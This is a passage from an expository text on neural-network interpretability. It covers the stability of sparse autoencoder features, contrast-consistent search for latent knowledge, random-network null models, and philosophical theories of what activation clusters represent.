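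To compare the results, they paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the angle between directions, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of the features qualified, and 30% did for larger SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

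Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these features had convincing labels. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal language, and its label scored 0.91 out of 1 when a language model used it to identify examples that activated the feature. The most similar feature in the other SAE seemed to respond to punctuation and short connecting words. An analyst with only the first SAE would have had no reason to suspect that the feature depended on the seed.

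The instability depends on the SAE's design and training. ReLU SAEs shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found over 90% of features in common. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way to divide activation space, not necessarily the network's own. But the network could still have its own features despite low overlap, since each SAE might find a different part of a much larger set.

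Leask and colleagues asked whether a larger SAE would complete that list. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Some features, including one for the phrase "make sure", added information that the smaller SAE had missed. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size.

Other features in the larger SAEs seemed to combine features from smaller ones. The sparsity penalty encourages this. For example, an SAE can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. With nine features, one for each combination, it needs only one active feature for each object. The nine-feature description is sparser, but it has no separate feature for blue.

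Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 directions of a first SAE to break such combinations into parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts with labels such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words that begin with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the feature's own label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

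The parts may not be basic either. Someone also chose the second SAE's dictionary size, and that SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions it was trained on. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and are unsure whether any fundamental set of features exists. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### The search for stable features

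Two papers from October 2026 argue that features can be more stable than this suggests. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the instability to the encoder, which must estimate every feature's value in one quick pass. Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation. It then corrects the shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty and discourages features that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

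ConSDL was tested on two image models and two language models. The average similarity between matched directions from different seeds was 0.84, a relative gain of 17.6% over the average of six SAE designs. The features' values on the same inputs had an average correlation of 0.78, a gain of 35.9%. The gains over the strongest competitor on each measure were smaller, at 1.9% and 13.3%. All four models are small, and ConSDL takes more computation than a standard SAE.

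Runs with different seeds can also agree on the same wrong answer if they share a mistaken assumption. Choi and colleagues accept that consistency alone does not establish that features are correct, although consistency and correctness were closely related in their tests with planted features. ConSDL still assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions, and its features depend on the settings. When the researchers made the dictionary four times as large and allowed more active features, one feature for golden retrievers corresponded to six features for details such as fur, tails and muzzle shape.

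Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) address dictionary size in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few "atomic" directions from a long list, with positive weights. If the inputs contain enough different combinations of these directions, and the directions are distinct enough for the weights to be recoverable, they prove that the list is unique in a strong sense. No other list that rebuilds the activations exactly can use fewer features per input, and any shorter list that does so must use at least twice as many for some inputs.

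They also prove that an SAE too small for the whole list should learn the most common features, and that larger SAEs should keep these while adding rarer ones. The basic proof holds only if each feature sometimes appears without any given other. If trees and pavements always appeared together, no SAE could separate them. Another proof covers one-way dependence, as when every text about jazz is also about music but some texts about music aren't about jazz. A large enough SAE should then learn a feature for each. The SAE must also allow the right number of active features, which nobody knows in advance.

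They tested this on two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had close matches in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, the share was at most 15%.

These results are compatible with the instability across seeds, because common features from a small SAE can persist in larger ones while the rarer features that the larger ones add vary from seed to seed. They are harder to reconcile with the results of Leask and colleagues, who found more combinations as SAEs grew, whereas Peng and colleagues expect combinations to break up eventually. Differences in sparsity may explain some of this conflict. Leask and colleagues kept the average number of active features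 between 35 and 44 at every size, while Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, a feature for words beginning with "a" disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones, but it no longer disappeared when they allowed more active features throughout.

Locatello and colleagues found that without any assumptions there are infinitely many solutions, but the uniqueness theorem shows that assuming a sparse sum of directions leaves only one. However, Peng and colleagues say that the theorem does not prove that atomic features exist, and they have not yet tested the theory on the activations inside a language model's layers.

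### Looking for truth by its logic

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth without truth labels, is a harder case for the fourth premise because the researcher chooses the concept but describes it only by its logical properties. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find the knowledge a language model contains even when its answers are false. People can't supply labels for questions they can't answer, but they know that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

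CCS starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and makes two versions of it, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". It records the model's activation for each. The two sets of activations differ in an obvious way, because one set comes from texts that end in "Yes" and the other from texts that end in "No". CCS removes most of this difference by subtracting each set's average. It then trains a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the answered question is true. If *p*⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ the probability for the "No" version, the probe minimises the average over all questions of

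L = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the loss has a second term that shrinks as the smaller probability approaches 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tried CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias toward one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When they put wrong answers in the prompt to mislead one of the models, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's did not. The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "true", so they used labels in one small way, to choose whichever side gave the higher accuracy on the test questions.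 They describe a way to avoid this in principle.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss is not specific to truth. A probe could detect any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing a digit. If it assigns *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 to every question that has the property, and the reverse to every question that doesn't, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0. The loss is then zero, its minimum. A probe that does this for digits gives the same answer to "Is 22+59=81?" and "Is 22+59=237?".

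Farquhar and colleagues also proved that imperfect probes have the same problem. Given any probe, someone can reverse its answers to any chosen questions by replacing each probability *p* for those questions with 1 − *p*. This leaves the first term of the loss unchanged but can change the second, because the original formula slightly favours low probabilities. For example, turning 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the second term from 0.04 to 0.01. They therefore use a symmetrical version of the loss, which stays exactly the same however many answers are reversed.

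These proofs show that such probes exist, not that training will find them. CCS uses a linear probe, which can only find properties that have a direction in the activations, and an arbitrary property may not have one. This limit may be why CCS works in practice. If so, its success comes from the activations and the kind of probe, not from the logical properties of truth.

Experiments showed that training does find such probes. Farquhar and colleagues gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS, k-means and a PCA-based method on the reviews fell to chance (50%). K-means and the PCA-based method predicted the added word well instead. Many of the CCS probes did too, some with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated that a character, Alice,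 thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The methods then predicted Alice's stated opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer.

Even then, the researchers could not be sure what the methods had found. The probes might have tracked Alice's opinion, or only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer. Ordinary changes to the prompt's wording also affected the results. On questions about common misconceptions, accuracy with Chinchilla improved when the prompt asked for literal answers, though the knowledge stored in the model should not depend on that instruction.

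*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the hidden assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once CCS has removed the one between "Yes" and "No". A researcher who adds "Banana" and "Shed" changes the model's activations in roughly the way that multiplying the second number by 100 changed the data in the animal example.

One response is to describe truth more fully, by searching for features that obey further rules of logic or probability. Hänni proposes this and extends the idea to concepts such as preference and utility. More rules would exclude many accidental properties, including the banana and shed examples. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more rules would be enough, because a language model may also represent what other people believe, and those beliefs can be just as consistent as its own knowledge. Hänni concedes a similar problem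 for utility, since the average of any quantity that depends on chance, such as the number of rainy days next month, satisfies the same rules as expected utility.

Burns has suggested that only a few features will behave like truth, so people could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting internet text requires tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Neither side has counted these features. Someone would still have to choose from even a short list, and where people don't know the answers, they would need a criterion other than accuracy.

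"Unsupervised" means only that the training objective contains no concept labels. This prevents an analyst from forcing a familiar category onto the activations example by example. The analyst can still choose the concept in advance, as in CCS, or use labels afterwards to choose between results, as Michael and colleagues did when they set their penalties. The analysis can also include any number of assumptions about scale, sparsity and shape, which are harder to inspect than a list of labels because they apply to every example at once. An analyst can at least vary these assumptions and report which groups still appear.

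## Whether the structure belongs to the network or to its data

Suppose k-means separates the pets from the wild animals however an analyst varies the scale and the settings. The grouping may already exist in the text, and the network may only reproduce it. People write about cats, dogs, hamsters and goldfish in similar sentences, with words such as "my", "feed" and "vet", and they use other words for wolves and sharks. The stable grouping therefore does not show that the network has learned the difference.

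A network's activations could reflect patterns in text with or without learning. Training might store the patterns in the network's weights, in which case the network has learned something, though perhaps only which words occur together. Or the patterns might be present in each input and persist through the layers even if the weights are random. Researchers were debating the role of the training text decades before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model.

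### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

In 1987, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg published NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. It took in a letter with its neighbours and produced a speech sound. To analyse the 80 units between input and output, the researchers computed the average activations for each of 79 letter-to-sound pairs, such as "c" pronounced as a hard "k", and clustered the averages (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990, *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*).

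In NETtalk, vowels fell into one cluster and consonants into another. Among the vowels, pairs that shared a letter were grouped together, while consonants tended to group by sound, so "p" was close to "b". The researchers trained several networks, starting from different random weights. Individual units behaved very differently from network to network, but the vowels were separate from the consonants every time. Churchland and Sejnowski stress that nobody had programmed this organisation into NETtalk.

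However, the result depended partly on human choices. The researchers averaged the activations for each letter-to-sound pair, which made those pairs the things to be grouped. The training targets also described each sound by features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, so similar sounds had similar targets. That alone could have made the network's activations for those sounds similar.

In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria clustered a later network of the same kind that gave each sound its own output unit instead of describing sounds by shared features. The averages for vowels still grouped together, so the result does not depend on how NETtalk's designers described the sounds. The grouping could still reflect English spelling, in which vowels occupy similar positions in words.

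Clustering individual words instead of averages put some words in the wrong group. "Give" landed among words with a long "i", such as "gibe", and "pint" among words with a short one, such as "tint", even though the network pronounced every word in its training set correctly. The clusters followed the spelling rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel before it, but missed the exceptions that the network had also learned. Bullinaria points out that the network does not use the distances on which the clustering relies. In this case, the clusters were a better guide to the regularities of English spelling than to how the network handled a particular word.

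### Word classes without a network

Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word in a sentence. At each step it received the current word and a copy of its own previous hidden state, which gave it a memory of earlier words. It received no labels marking words as nouns or verbs, but clustering its hidden states produced a tree that matched categories of grammar and meaning. The philosopher Andy Clark thought such an analysis, once interpreted, might be the closest these networks come to a classical theory of what a system knows.

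Steven Finch and Nick Chater then obtained similar trees without a network. *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* (Thornton, 1994) describes their method. They took a large collection of messages from online discussion groups, counted how often words appeared at nearby positions before and after each common word, and clustered the common words by these counts.

Four sentences show why this works: "the cat sleeps", "the dog sleeps", "the cat eats" and "the dog eats". "Cat" comes after "the" twice, and before "sleeps" and "eats" once each. "Dog" has the same counts. "Sleeps" and "eats" each come once after "cat" and once after "dog", so their counts match too. Grouping words with the same counts puts the nouns together and the verbs together. In Finch and Chater's much larger collection, the groups closely resembled Elman's and were sometimes better.

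Thornton concluded that analyses like Elman's mainly reveal "something statistical about the environment in which the networks were trained". People had hoped that clusters would connect a network's weights and units to the symbols and concepts of ordinary psychology. If plain counting gives the same clusters, they seem to have little to do with Elman's use of a network. Thornton added that this evidence concerned only language and one type of network.

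Finch and Chater interpreted their results differently. They thought the network was successfully sampling the statistics of its text. A network with random weights has no record of which words go together, so it must acquire one to predict the next word well. If its hidden states come to reflect those statistics, the network has learned them. Finding a pattern in the text therefore doesn't show that the network failed to learn it.

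Thornton partly agrees, saying that Finch and Chater had in effect identified what the network computes but not how. Thornton also considers statistics compatible with real categories. Some classes are arbitrary, such as blue things that have been within six feet of someone singing "Amazing Grace". But many natural categories may leave regular traces in the data, and people may learn the categories from those traces too.

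Thornton's argument still limits what the clusters can show. We would expect these clusters from a network that has learned which words appear in similar contexts, so they can't show that it has learned anything more. They also can't show that the network uses that information the way a clustering algorithm does, as "give" and "pint" illustrate.

### The same comparison with modern language models

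In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) revived this comparison for probes. Gurnee and Tegmark had trained linear probes that could predict where places are and when historical figures died from the activations of the language model Llama-2. They took this as evidence that the model represents the real world, not just superficial statistics. Barenholtz trained the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. For names of several words, Barenholtz averaged the words' vectors.

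Barenholtz also tried static entity vectors, which record the associations of a particular person or place instead of the words in its name. The scores below give the share of variation that each probe predicted on new examples, where 1 is perfect:

| Source of the numbers | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe), averaged | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Static entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
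| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Fixed associations therefore account for much of what the probes found. The entity vectors have an unfair advantage, since someone has already identified the right person or place, while Llama-2 has to identify it from the name. But Llama-2 was also much more precise about places, with a median error of 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors.

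These scores are weak evidence of whether the network has anything like a map. Guessing the average position of each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Countries have their own languages, institutions and famous people, so associations between words are a good guide to which country a place is in. Llama-2 was better than the static vectors at ordering places within a country, but still not good at it.

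In another test, Barenholtz predicted Llama-2's activations from static word vectors and removed the predictable part. That part was at most a third of the variation in the activations, but removing it cut the probe's score for latitude and longitude from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. The probe therefore relied mostly on information that the word vectors also contained. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack models of the world. Their advantage over word vectors could come from richer associations or from something of a different kind, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these. It also has no bearing on evidence from interventions.

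Some theoretical work suggests how patterns in text become arrangements of activations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces such arrangements to symmetries in how often pairs of words occur together, and finds the arrangements in both word vectors and large language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree, tend to occur together more often. It derives the resulting geometry of word vectors, in which finer distinctions appear as the vectors get longer. A tree of clusters is therefore not surprising in a network trained on text.

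*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) studies attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Early in training, replacing a model's attention with its average pattern did not affect performance, and that pattern correlated strongly with how often words occurred together. This supports Finch and Chater's reading because it shows that training builds the statistics of the text into the network's attention mechanism.

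### Random networks as null models

Counting words tests whether a pattern could come from the training text. To test whether a result depends on training, researchers can run the same analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the claimed property. If they get the same result, that result isn't evidence for the claim.

Bullinaria used a simple version of this idea with discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates chosen groups. With 160 words and 300 hidden units, it separated long from short "i" sounds perfectly, but it separated random groups of the same words just as well. The perfect separation was uninformative because there were so many dimensions and so few points. With all 511 such words in the training set, the score was 0.98 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones, but the direction still failed to classify new words that the network handled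 correctly.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used whole networks as null models. They took five language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Random weights:** every set of weights replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.
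- **Random weights, trained embeddings:** as above, but keeping the trained vectors that stand for tokens at the model's input and output.
- **Step 0:** the model as it was before training began.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with a fresh random vector for every token, so that "cat" never has the same vector twice.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs of similar design on 100 million tokens of text each, with one at every layer of the smallest models and at every fourth layer of the largest. They picked 100 features at random from each SAE and used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to write a label for each feature. To score a label, they gave the same model passages with certain tokens marked and had it use the label to judge whether those were the tokens that activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

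For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained network and all three randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well. The trained networks had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. Longer SAE training and different dictionary sizes did not change the overall pattern much.

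### Why the scores overlapped

Many features in the random networks responded to a single word, such as "tasks", "small" or "papers". A network with random weights still starts from the same vector each time "tasks" appears, and applies the same calculations to it. Occurrences of the word therefore stay recognisable, and an SAE can give them a feature. The strongest examples for this feature all contained "tasks", but the explainer's label described a broader concept, nouns for jobs and responsibilities.

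The noise control supports this explanation. Its weights were fully trained, but its tokens had no consistent vectors, and the scores fell to chance. A high score therefore depended on tokens being recognisable from one occurrence to the next, which doesn't require training.

Heap and colleagues also show why random weights need not destroy the structure that an SAE looks for. In matrix form, the sparse sum that an SAE assumes for an activation *x* is

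*x* = *Dz*

where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* holds the amounts, most of them zero. Multiplying by any set of weights *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but *z* is the same and still mostly zeros. Real layers do more than multiply. When Heap and colleagues put artificial data through a small random network that also replaced negative values with zero, its outputs had a fairly sparse description even when the inputs had none. Random networks might therefore preserve sparse structure or create it, and they leave open which matters more in Pythia.

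The scoring method also favours simple features, because a label for a single word is easy to write and check. In a trained model, a feature for the word "black" scored 0.993. Another feature, in a late layer, scored 0.713. All five of its displayed examples mentioned Procter & Gamble, but its label described short fragments of words. A network could contain more sophisticated features and get no higher average score, because the explainer is worse at describing them.

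To look for this difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on token *i* in the feature's strongest examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The entropy of a feature's activity across tokens is zero if the feature responds to only one token, and rises as the activity spreads more evenly over more tokens. Average entropy rose from early layers to late ones in the trained models. It tended to be low in the random networks, where features did not become more complex with depth.

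Entropy was high throughout the noise control, so high entropy alone can't distinguish an abstract concept from a list of unrelated words. One feature in the control had an entropy of 0.556 and a label that scored 0.503, no better than chance. In the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, a feature for parts of surnames had an entropy of 0.639 and a label that scored 0.900. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and still followed a pattern the label captured. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, but it does show that networks with similar average scores can contain different kinds of features.

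### Where trained and random networks come apart

Heap and colleagues cite two studies with a different outcome. In one, published in 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that label scores did distinguish trained from random one-layer networks. This fits the larger gap Heap and colleagues saw in small models, but it doesn't explain why the gap shrinks as models get larger.

The other study, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), trained SAEs on networks that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello. The networks' training data contained only lists of moves, not board positions. The researchers wrote down properties of the board in advance, such as "there is a knight on f3". For each property, they found the SAE feature that detected it best, and they averaged the results into a score called coverage.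 Heap and colleagues report that SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so an SAE trained to find rarely active ingredients will find something meaningful even in a random network. A useful idea in chess need not be rare. The scoring probably matters too. A feature gets a good label score for any pattern that is easy to describe, including the presence of a word. It gets a good coverage score for the knight only if it reflects whether the piece is still on f3 several moves later, which no single token reveals.

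Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that coverage depends on researchers' preconceptions, because the researchers have to list the properties first, as they would for a probe.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a difference without such a list. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed, and called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, though its features could still get high label scores. (They call this a dead-salmon baseline, after a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish.)

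Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence of training than a good label is, at least in GPT-2. But it doesn't settle Thornton's dispute with Finch and Chater, because the training text has the same statistics for every seed, so an SAE could find the same word associations each time.

### Choosing a null model to fit the claim

Whether a random network is a suitable null model depends on what the analyst is claiming:

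| Claim | A comparison that lacks what is claimed |
|---|---|
| The groups are more distinct than arbitrary ones | The same activations, grouped at random |
| The result depends on recognising particular tokens | Trained weights, with fresh noise for each token |
| Training produced the result | The same network with random weights |
| Training did more than supply the word vectors | Random weights with trained embeddings |
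| The network has learned more than word associations | Word counts or static word vectors |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) keeps the trained network and randomises parts of the SAE instead, to test what the SAE's own training contributes.

If an analyst claims only that a feature responds to the word "tasks", a random network cannot serve as a null model, because the claim is also true of the random network's feature. Heap and colleagues allow that an SAE may faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs. But it would be wrong to say that the random network had learned the feature.

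A match with a random network also doesn't show that a trained network's features are artefacts. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more from trained models, and that average scores are a poor way to tell. Random networks are of little help in studying which features a network uses, because they predict text so badly that replacing their activations with an SAE's reconstruction doesn't show which features matter for good predictions.

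Beating a random network can be misleading too. Suppose an analyst gives the eight animal names, each a single token, one at a time to a network with random weights and random embeddings. The vector for "cat" is no more likely to be near "dog" than near "shark". If k-means happens to return two groups of four, all 35 possible splits are equally likely. A trained network that separates pets from wild animals has almost certainly learned the division in training. But a table of neighbouring words might produce the same two groups. If it did, the analyst could say that the network had learned which animals people write about in similar ways, and would need other evidence to say that it had learned what a pet is.

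## What makes a cluster a representation of something

Even if further evidence shows that the network has learned more than which animals people write about in similar ways, an annotator must still decide what the first cluster represents. The label "pets" fits cat, dog, hamster and goldfish, and excludes wolf, lion, shark and eagle. So does "small animals", if we measure an eagle by its wingspan, and so does "harmless animals", if we count dogs as harmless.

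### Labels that new inputs can and can't separate

The eight activations can't show which label is right, because all three labels divide these animals in the same way. But the labels make different predictions about a horse (if we count horses as pets) and a wild mouse:

| Label for the first cluster | Where the horse should go | Where the wild mouse should go |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | First cluster | Second cluster |
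| Small animals | Second cluster | First cluster |
| Harmless animals | First cluster | First cluster |

If the horse's activation is (8.6, 4.0) and the mouse's is (1.4, 3.9), only the label "small animals" fits all ten animals. If both activations fall in the second cluster, none of the three labels fits.

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, retells a story about a network that learned to tell photographs of tanks from photographs without tanks, but failed badly on a new batch. In the original batch, all the tank pictures had been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned the difference in light. Until the new photographs arrived, "contains a tank" and "taken in the morning" were equally good labels. The researchers never published the work, so the story is useful as an illustration but is weak evidence.

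No input could prove some labels wrong. "Animals whose first number is below about 5" will always fit the first cluster because it only describes the activations. Someone who favours "pets" can change the label to "pets and mice" after seeing the mouse, and can keep adding exceptions. Because this network receives only names, no input can show whether "pets" or "words for pets" is the right label.

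Someone defending the label "pets" could also say that it is correct and the network has made a mistake about the mouse. That might be true, since networks do make mistakes. But unless we can tell a mistake from a wrong label, we could use the same reply to defend any label against any input. Andy Clark's suggestion that an interpreted cluster analysis is the nearest thing to a theory of what a network knows therefore leaves open what makes an interpretation correct.

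### Positions and distances

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that an activation's content depends on its position in activation space, so nearby activations have similar contents. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list several findings that his proposal would explain. For example, people tend to agree about which things are similar, and they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

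Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore called this view "state-space semantics" and objected to it in 1992. Two concepts can have similar positions only if they are in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meaning. A second network might also put cat at (1.0, 4.0), but if its first number tracks how noisy an animal is, the shared position isn't evidence that both networks represent the same concept. To compare the networks, we would first have to know what their dimensions mean, but the theory was supposed to explain meaning.

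Laakso and Cottrell replied that we can ignore the dimensions and compare distances. Their procedure is to give two networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. Suppose a second network produces three numbers per animal, and puts cat at (2.0, 1.0, 5.0), dog at (2.3, 1.4, 5.0) and wolf at (4.1, 3.8, 5.0). The distances are:

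| Pair | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| Cat and wolf | 7.00 | 3.50 |
| Dog and wolf | 6.00 | 3.00 |

The correlation between the networks' distances is almost exactly 1, even though the networks produce different activation values and different numbers of values. Rotating or shifting all of a network's activations together would not change the distances between them, and multiplying every distance by the same factor would not change the correlation.

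They tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network had three hidden units, so each sample produced three hidden activation values. They encoded the samples in four ways. Three encodings described the light from each sample, using decimals, binary digits or bell-shaped patterns of activity. The fourth gave only the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627. They trained five networks on each encoding, each starting from different random weights.

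Every correlation was above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding and above 0.8 between networks with different encodings. Some of this similarity came from the inputs, since the decimal and bell-shaped encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other and about 0.6 with the binary one. The list numbers are a better test because they had almost no correlation with the other encodings. Networks trained on them matched the others somewhat less well, but the list was in order of colour, so even these inputs contained a strong hint about the colours. In a later version, published in 2000, the researchers varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Shea reports that the trained networks still arranged the colours similarly, except those with fewer than three hidden units.

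Laakso and Cottrell hold that points in two spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distance relations. The animal example shows why this is too strong. A second network could reproduce all 28 distances between the eight animals, and "pets", "small animals" and "harmless animals" would fit its first cluster as well as they fit ours. We would know that the networks group these animals alike, but not which property each one uses. If one network tracked size and the other tracked tameness, they might put "horse" in different clusters.

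Fodor and Lepore also objected in 1999 that an extra hidden unit adds a dimension of meaning, so networks with different numbers of units can't share contents, just as "wet and drinkable" differs from "wet, drinkable and H₂O". Shea answers that this assumes each unit has its own meaning. Churchland had moved away from that assumption by 1998. In his revised view, a point's content depends on its position relative to other meaningful points and on its causal relations to features of the environment. Only the causal relations could determine whether our first cluster represents pets or small animals.

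### Clusters as vehicles

Philosophers distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the internal state that carries the information, from its *content*, what that state represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that interpretability researchers use "feature" for both. "The model has a living-room feature" can mean that one direction in its activations responds to certain inputs, or that the model represents living rooms. For the feature that responded to "living room" in English but did not respond to the French, the first claim was true and the second was doubtful. The distinction also separates the question of what models learn to represent from the question of which internal states do the representing.

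Shea proposes that the vehicles of representation are clusters of activations. The thesis presents this as an alternative to the common assumption that each unit in a layer represents some property and an activation represents their combination. *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007) also argues that researchers should say explicitly what they take the vehicles to be.

Shea has several objections to treating single units as vehicles. A unit often responds to an odd assortment of inputs, so its content would be a long list joined by "or". Networks trained on the same task rarely have matching units, so the units can't explain how these networks all succeed. A unit in an untrained network also responds to some inputs, so it too would represent something, which Shea considers absurd.

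To find the clusters, an analyst trains the network, runs the training examples through it again, and clusters the activations for those it classifies correctly. The analyst leaves out the misclassified examples because the clusters are supposed to explain how the network gets things right. Under this restriction, a network with random weights has no vehicles, even if its activations form groups, because it has not learned to classify anything.

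The case for grouping by distance is that nearby activations send similar signals to the next layer, whatever the weights. But how similar those signals are depends on the weights, and as the earlier rescaling showed, the distances can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Shea suggests judging distances by how much they change the next layer's response, which would deal with this problem.

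The clusters also depend on examples from outside the network. The network's weights determine how it would respond to any input, but they don't show which parts of activation space the inputs will occupy. Once an analyst has used the examples to find a region, they can describe it without mentioning the examples. For instance, the first cluster is the region where the first number is roughly between 1 and 2.

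### What a cluster's content depends on

Under Shea's rule for content, a cluster represents the property that its examples share, that distinguishes them from the examples in other clusters, and that is relevant to what the network's outputs represent. When people train a network on labelled examples, its outputs represent what those people intended.

The first two parts do not distinguish between our three labels, so the choice depends on the third part. If the network predicts what size of cage an animal needs, the first cluster represents small animals. If it predicts whether the animal is likely to be in a vet's waiting room, "pets" is the better label. If it predicts whether the animal is safe to approach, "harmless animals" seems right, but small size also helps make an animal safe, so the rule does not always select a single label.

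Shea means the theory to cover networks that predict the next word, but it leaves more than one candidate for what a cluster in a language model represents. An animal's size, its tameness and its danger to people all affect which words are likely to follow its name, so all three properties are relevant to the output.

The rule is stricter about artificial properties. Suppose one cluster contains only red things and another only blue things. Someone could label the first "red or blue or green or yellow" and the second "red or blue or green or purple". The labels differ, and each fits its cluster. Shea excludes such labels by allowing only properties that can take part in causal explanations, and leaves it to other philosophers to say which properties those are. This also rules out "pets and mice", but not "pets", since the fact that people keep an animal explains a lot about it.

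What a cluster represents also depends on the network's history. Suppose the output concerns cage sizes and a horse falls in the first cluster. If the horse was a training example that the network handled correctly, the cluster's examples aren't all small, so "small" can't be its content. If the horse first appears after training, the cluster already represents small animals, so the network has misrepresented the horse as small. The activations could be identical in both cases. Shea spends a chapter defending this dependence on history, because many philosophers think that what a system represents should depend only on its present state and surroundings.

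Two networks can have the same contents without matching distances, because their clusters could be arranged differently. Shea treats a close match in distances as enough to show that the contents are the same, provided that both networks learned to give the same outputs for the same examples. But suppose two people train identical networks on our eight animals, with 1 as the correct answer for the first four and 0 for the rest. One person means "pet" by 1 and the other means "small". The distances match perfectly, but by Shea's own rule the contents may differ. A close match is therefore enough only if the outputs have the same meaning as well as the same numbers.
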